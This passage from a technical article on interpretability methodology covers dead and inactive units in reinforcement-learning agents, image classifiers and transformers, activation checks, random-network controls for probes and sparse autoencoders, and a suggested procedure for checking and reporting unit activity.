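Norton also silenced all the live units, and the Pong agents fell to −21, the lowest possible score. That result is almost guaranteed, because if the other units are silent, the layer gives the same output for every screen and the agent can't respond to what is happening in the game. After only 5 million training steps, the agents still scored about −21 with all their units working, so silencing the live units could not show whether the agents depended on them. Norton nevertheless took the score of −21 in that test as a sign that they already did.

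Another argument relied on sticky actions, a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move. According to the first paper, Pong agents kept 1 to 3 live units without sticky actions and 5 to 11 when Norton introduced sticky actions gradually, which could suggest that a harder game needs more units. The later paper gives the range without sticky actions as 3 to 8, which overlaps with 5 to 11.

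### The same game with a different count

In the later paper, Norton changed the offset but not the game by training two agents for each of six random encoders, one on ordinary Pong screens and one on screens with the average screen subtracted. A unit now counted as live if it fired on at least 1% of 25,000 saved screens. The target training score was 18, on Pong's scale of −21 to 21.

| Encoder | Screens | Final offset | Live units, of 64 | Steps to a score of 18 |
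|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Ordinary | 24 to 34 | 3 to 6 | Not reached in 50 million |
| Frozen | Average subtracted | 0.7 to 0.8 | 59 to 63 | 3.3 to 4.6 million |
| Trained | Ordinary | About 0.4 | 63 to 64 | 2.8 to 4.6 million |

The first two rows have the same game and encoders, so the game's complexity can't explain the difference. Norton therefore withdrew the earlier interpretation. Twelve shorter repeat runs with the average screen subtracted also reached 18 within 5 million steps.

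Norton also added a fixed vector to the encoder's output without changing the screens. Agents kept 56 to 63 live units when the vector lowered the offset, and 2 or 3 when it raised the offset.

Despite the low count on ordinary screens, the encoder's output still contained the information needed to play. A linear fit to that output predicted the positions of the ball and paddles with an R² of at least 0.83. The problem was probably in the layer after the encoder, though the fit doesn't test that directly.

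The number of live units can also change during training. With a trained encoder on ordinary screens, it fell to between 16 and 23 within the first half a million steps, then recovered to 63 or 64. A researcher who counted only at the low point might have concluded that these agents were losing their ability to learn, but they mastered the game shortly afterward.

### More live units, but not better play

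Reviving units doesn't guarantee better learning. In Breakout, subtracting the average screen raised the number of live units from 9–26 to 30–37 but didn't clearly improve the average score over training. That score changed by between −5.4 and +8.9 points, while repeated runs with the same encoder differed by up to 16.5 points. The agents did reach a score of 10 about three to five times sooner, but agents with trained encoders still averaged about 200 points more.

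Norton doesn't know why the two games differ. One possible reason is that subtracting the average screen left an offset of 2.9 to 4.2 in Breakout, measured on screens from random play, compared with less than 0.8 in Pong. Norton didn't test whether removing the remaining offset would help.

Lowering the learning rate also kept more units alive without improving scores. Dividing the rate for the 64-unit layer by 49 left 36 to 46 units alive in Breakout, but the agents scored lower than at the normal rate. In Pong, it left 34 to 41 alive, and no agent reached a score of 0 within 50 million steps. The lower rate may have slowed learning by itself, so these results don't show that the additional units were useless. In image classifiers, raising the offset cut the median number of live units from 58 to 19 of 64, while median accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.4%.

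In 420 small networks trained on handwritten digits, the logarithm of the number of live units explained 69% of the variation in test error, compared with 59% for the logarithm of the layer's width. The number of live units may therefore be a better measure of a network's size than layer width when the networks share a task and a training method.

### Does a harder task change the count?

Norton tested task difficulty more directly in image classifiers, and the direction of the effect depended on the test. In networks with one output per class, harder tasks generally left fewer units alive. For example, Norton had networks sort the same images from four classes into two groups, using either an easy or a hard grouping. The hard grouping left fewer live units in all 15 pairs of networks, though not in a version with a constant added to the encoder's biases.

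When the networks had eight outputs regardless of the number of classes, the median number of live units rose from 10 with two classes to 50 with 32 classes, at a steady offset. This supports the original interpretation in that one setting. But if a harder task can either raise or lower the count, we can't tell how hard a task is from the count alone.

A test in Breakout was inconclusive. Norton used sticky actions to make the game harder, but they lowered the score in only four of six pairs of runs, and the plan required at least five.

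### Are the counted units the ones the agent uses?

Norton planned to check the counts by silencing units in trained agents. Silencing the live units should ruin the score, and silencing the units counted as dead should barely change it. The second test is more informative because the 1% rule also counts rarely active units as dead, and those units can still affect the score.

The check passed in the first Breakout experiments, barely passed in Space Invaders, and failed in three other experiments. Norton didn't run it on the Pong agents in the table. The jump from 3–6 to 59–63 is therefore a reliable change in how many units fire often, but we don't know how many of those units the agents rely on.

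The study has other limits. It used small networks and three Atari games, and most settings had one run per encoder. Repeated runs with the same Breakout encoder differed by up to seven live units. Several tests also missed the thresholds Norton had set in advance. For example, the rank correlation between offset and live units in Breakout was −0.75, but the plan required −0.8 or lower.

Changing the offset in the agents also changed the size of the layer's inputs. In an older Breakout experiment, subtracting the average screen cut that size by about 70%. With smaller inputs, each training step changes a unit's input sum less, so part of the offset's effect may come from step size. This matters for explaining why the units died, but not for Norton's correction, because the game stayed the same.

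### Comparing counts between tasks or models

A difference in live units between two tasks could come from the inputs alone, since a larger offset leaves more units dead whatever the task. A study that compares counts should therefore report the offset, the counting rule and the point in training. It should also specify the inputs, because the same Breakout encoders had offsets of about 3 on a mixed set of screens and 13 to 18 on screens from random play.

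Reporting the offset makes a confounded comparison easier to spot, but it doesn't remove the confounding. To test the effect of difficulty, a researcher can keep the inputs and starting weights fixed and change only the labels, as Norton did with the two groupings. Training copies of two networks on the same new targets, as in the 2023 DQN study, is a better way to compare how well they can still learn than counting their live units.

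Norton also suggests using a frozen random encoder as a control when studying a layer trained on fixed features. If the layer keeps about as many live units with the random encoder as with the real one, the count is weak evidence about what the real encoder learned. Norton hasn't tried this control on other models.

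## Should a check for inactive units come before mechanistic analysis?

Mechanistic analysis tries to explain a network's output by what its internal parts do. A quick check of the activations for inactive units is worthwhile beforehand for unfamiliar kinds of model, for the feedforward units of ReLU networks, and before training a sparse autoencoder. The case for checking is weaker for the residual stream of well-studied SiLU models. Any inactive unit the check finds deserves a closer look, but the finding alone doesn't justify deleting it.

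### What the check costs

The basic check takes one pass over a sample of inputs. For each unit, the program keeps four running totals: the number of non-zero outputs and the sums of the outputs, their absolute values and their squares. These give the firing rate, mean, dormancy score and variance, and the means and variances give the offset. At eight bytes per number, the totals for a layer of 4,096 units take 131 kilobytes.

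Effective rank takes more memory because it requires the whole covariance matrix, which is 134 megabytes for 4,096 units and 3.7 gigabytes for a Nemotron-H block with 21,504.

Rounding can spoil the check for near-constant dimensions. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 3,500 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its squares are around 12 million, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1 apart, which is too coarse to preserve a variance of 0.01. Double-precision totals solve this, but only if the activations themselves are precise enough. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores values between 2,048 and 4,096 in steps of 16, so this coordinate could look exactly constant.

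### A fault that a histogram revealed

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* documents a check for inactive units in detail. Bird-MAE is a transformer trained on bird sounds. A researcher was training TopK autoencoders on its residual stream, and about 80% of the latents were dead from the start.

The researcher compared Bird-MAE with DINOv3, whose activations were known to be well behaved. From layer 14 of 24 in each model, they recorded 300,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers, then plotted all 307 million values in a histogram. Most of Bird-MAE's values formed a cluster similar to DINOv3's but more spread out. A second cluster, far to the right, consisted entirely of values from coordinate 296, which ranged from 2,549 to 4,625.

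The researcher followed one recording through the network to find the source, averaging each coordinate over the recording's 256 tokens. Coordinate 296 was normal before the first block, rose to about 2,200 after it and stayed large. The other 1,023 coordinates mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The first attention output looked normal, but the first feedforward output was enormous at coordinate 296, and so were the output weights that write to it.

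Bird-MAE can function despite this outlier because later blocks normalise the stream before using it. The normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and the gain for coordinate 296 is close to zero. The autoencoder was first trained on activations recorded before that step. When the researcher switched to recording them after the normalisation that precedes each feedforward block, training worked normally. The record does not include the share of dead units after the change.

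The mean and variance of each coordinate would have revealed this fault immediately, but a search for zeros would have missed it.

The case also shows why Simon and colleagues rescale each token's vector before calculating the offset. Coordinate 296 varied a lot between tokens, but that variation could hardly make a dead latent active. When the coordinate doubles, the largest term in every latent's input sum doubles too, which changes neither that term's sign nor the latents' ranking. But the variation adds to the total variance, which lowers the raw offset. Based on the coordinate's range alone, the raw offset could have been as low as about 3. After rescaling, the offset would be at least about 8 if the other coordinates stayed within ±10 on individual tokens.

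With this fix, the autoencoder describes what the feedforward block receives, not the stream itself. Studying the stream requires another remedy, and the usual one, centring, might not be enough. If coordinate 296's values were spread evenly over its range, its standard deviation would be about 600. Even if every other coordinate had a standard deviation of 10, coordinate 296 would still account for 78% of the variance after centring. Simon and colleagues found that normalising without learned gains is no substitute either.

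The bird-sound case is only moderate evidence for routine checks. The researcher looked at the activations because training had visibly failed, and people rarely write up a histogram that shows nothing unusual. A stronger reason to check first is that analyses can go wrong without any visible sign. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto noticed that dead units were distorting their class correlations only when they looked for the cause of an unexpected rise in distances.

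### Explore first, test later

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. He advises researchers who are exploring to run many quick experiments, plot their data in different ways and keep asking whether they are learning enough for the time spent. When they test a hypothesis, strong baselines, bug checks and a search for other explanations become central. The write-up has to persuade a sceptic, which is harder than persuading oneself.

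A histogram of activations belongs in the exploration stage because it takes minutes and may change which question is worth asking. Its main advantage is speed, which is lost if a researcher spends a week perfecting a count of dead units before knowing whether the layer matters.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends a different default check, which is to test for correlated activations. It examines claims that a few neurons can predict when a language model will make things up. Researchers often find such neurons with an L1-penalised probe, which gives most neurons a weight of zero. If several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the probe's choice among them is largely arbitrary. The paper therefore also recommends judging separately whether a set of neurons predicts a behaviour and whether the behaviour comes from them. A count of dead units can't replace the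 correlation test, because two neurons with nearly the same signal can both be live.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader demand. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. It had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

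The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It asks researchers to state their uncertainty and test each finding against explicit alternatives. One alternative is that a random network would give the same result. If a researcher analyses B random networks and r of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

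p = (1 + r) ÷ (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are therefore enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applied this test to linear probes, using 100 random networks each time. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The paper also trained probes on Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that, so training had helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

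These recommendations allow a quick first look. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A researcher can plot activations without a random control, but needs one before claiming that training gave a layer some property.

### Random controls need a count too

A random network may have more or fewer live units than the trained one, which can distort the comparison. Suppose a trained layer has 1,229 live units out of 4,096, while nearly all units in its random copy are live. A probe on the copy has over three times as many live inputs and may do better for that reason alone. The trained layer could then fail the test even though training had added information. The table shows how this applies to several controls that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists.

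| Control | What it changes | Live units compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Only the labels | The same |
| Random rotation of the layer's activations | The axes, but not the distances between examples | Almost always all live, with the same rank |
| New random weights, in one block or all | The computation | Can differ a lot |
| A partly trained checkpoint | The amount of training | Can differ |

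Rotation is useful for testing claims about single units, but not for testing an ordinary ridge probe on the same layer. The ridge penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, which rotation doesn't change, so the probe's accuracy stays the same.

Random controls are especially important for sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, automatic descriptions of the latents scored about equally well for both. But the latents from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models were less tied to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues recommend using random baselines routinely. They argue that average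 scores can't show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

The scores cover 100 latents per autoencoder, from dictionaries of up to 262,144, so the number of live latents should be reported with the score for both the trained and the random model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead, keeping its encoder or decoder at or near its random starting weights. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

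They also trained autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some far rarer than others. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. A count of dead latents can't detect this failure, because a latent can fire regularly and still point in the wrong direction.

The random control should also be about as sparse as the real autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* matched a random encoder to a published autoencoder so that about 125 latents fired on each input in both. The random encoder scored 0.744 on a probing benchmark, well below the real autoencoder. Without this baseline, a reader could take a score of 0.744 as a sign of modest success.

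### Objections and replies

Thresholds give researchers room to choose a result. Five cut-offs for dormancy and three ways to handle undefined correlations make 15 versions of an analysis. If there is no real effect and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 54%. In practice the versions aren't independent, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The best protection is to fix the rule before seeing the main result and to show how the result changes with the threshold. Skipping the check doesn't avoid the problem, because the software still has to handle undefined correlations somehow.

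Researchers can look at the activations first and still get the benefit of fixing a rule in advance, as long as the rule uses only the activations and they haven't yet seen the main result. Counting inactivity separately for each class also uses the labels, so it is safer to set that rule on a separate sample.

Excluding every unit below an activity threshold can also remove rare but important ones. Counting the units avoids this risk, and a researcher can then exclude only those that were zero on every example and list the rarely active ones separately. The next step is to silence the rarely active units and measure the effect on the inputs that activate them. This takes much longer than counting, so it makes sense only when the conclusion depends on those units.

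The check may gain little for the residual stream of a SiLU model, which rarely contains zeros. The offset is also seldom a problem in language models. Simon and colleagues found that centring made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia. Someone working on a popular model could reuse published figures for its layers instead of repeating the check. But LLaMA2-7B uses SiLU and has massive activations in its residual stream, so it is worth checking a new model's means and variances at least once.

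Another argument is that researchers could apply the remedy, centring, without measuring anything. Simon and colleagues recommend it for most models, and doing it through the autoencoder's starting bias adds no computation when the autoencoder runs. Researchers who always centre have less need to know the offset. But they would still have to measure effective rank to find the layers where centring isn't enough, and centring doesn't help with undefined correlations or units that are silent in some classes.

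The hardest objection to answer is that nobody seems to have measured how often a routine check changes a conclusion. The main argument for the check is that it takes little time. If it takes one hour and catching a fault early saves 160 hours of work, it saves time overall when it finds such a fault in more than one project in 160. That rate seems likely for a new architecture or a new kind of data, and less likely for a model that has already been studied many times.

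### A suggested procedure

Several sources recommend or use individual steps of this procedure, but none recommends the whole sequence, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Write down the setting.** Record the layer, the exact point where the activations are read, the inputs, and the rule for calling a unit dead, including any threshold.
2. **Plot all the values.** Compare the histogram with one from a model known to be well behaved, as OSU NLP Group advises.
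3. **Calculate firing rates.** Count the units that never fire, always fire, or fire fewer than a set number of times, such as 30. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* also looks for units that are identical on the sample before it compares two layers. Note the number of dead units halfway through the sample as well. If it falls from 2,950 to 2,867 by the end, 83 of the units were only rarely active, and a larger sample would probably reveal more.
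4. **Calculate means and variances.** Flag any coordinate whose mean is many times its standard deviation, and any coordinate that holds a large share of the total variance.
5. **Calculate the offset.** Rescale each token's vector first if tokens differ a lot in size. Norton and Simon and colleagues both propose measuring the offset before training anything on fixed activations. Norton suggests subtracting the mean if the offset is large.
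6. **Calculate the effective rank after centring.** For autoencoders, compare it with the 2% threshold that Simon and colleagues use for whitening, and calculate it by their formula.
7. **Count silent units in each class.** Do this whenever the analysis computes something separately for each class, language or task. The 20% cut-off that Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used is one possible rule for exclusion, and a minimum number of firings in every class would be stricter.
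8. **Test the check.** Kutluozen and colleagues tested their activity audit by forcing every unit's input sum to be positive, and the audit correctly reported that every unit was always on. A simpler test is to set 100 live units to zero and confirm that the dead count rises by 100.
9. **Run the main analysis twice.** Fix the rule for exclusion, then analyse all units and only the live ones. Do the same for any random control, using its own count of live units.

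The two results in step 9 should be identical for measures that dead units can't affect, such as linear CKA. If such a measure changes, either the code has a bug or the deleted units were not completely silent. For other measures, such as a mean correlation, the gap between the two results shows how much the inactive units contribute, and readers need both numbers.

Few studies need every step. The next table assumes that the researcher has already written down the setting and plotted the values.

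| Method | Most useful steps | Usually unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on feedforward units | Firing rates; variances if standardising; live-unit rerun if ranking or sampling units | Offset |
| Linear probe on the residual stream | Means and variances | Search for exact zeros |
| Probe that inverts a covariance matrix | Firing rates, variances, all eigenvalues; silence by class if each class has its own matrix | Offset |
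| Correlations between units | Firing rates, silence by class, live-unit rerun | Offset |
| Comparing layers with CKA | Shuffled control, number of live units | Deleting dead units |
| Sparse autoencoder | Offset, effective rank, count of dead latents after training | Silence by class |
| Features per unit | Firing rates on the data used to count features; rank | Offset |
| Deleting units to explain an output | Firing rates, means, separate results for rare inputs | Effective rank |

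### What to report

A short paragraph or an appendix table is usually enough. It should include:

- the layer and the point where the activations were read
- the number of examples, and the number of separate documents or images they came from
- the counting rule and any threshold
- the numbers of units that never fired, rarely fired and always fired, by class if the analysis uses classes
- the offset, which Norton recommends giving with any count of dead or dormant units, and whether the vectors were rescaled first
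- the effective rank and its formula, if the analysis depends on it
- the main result with all units and with live units only
- the same counts for any random control.

Part of the report on an invented study of correlations between units might read: "In block 2, after the activation function, 2,867 of 4,096 units were zero on all 2 million tokens from 4,000 documents. The mean correlation was 0.22 over pairs of live units and 0.02 over all pairs, with undefined correlations set to zero."
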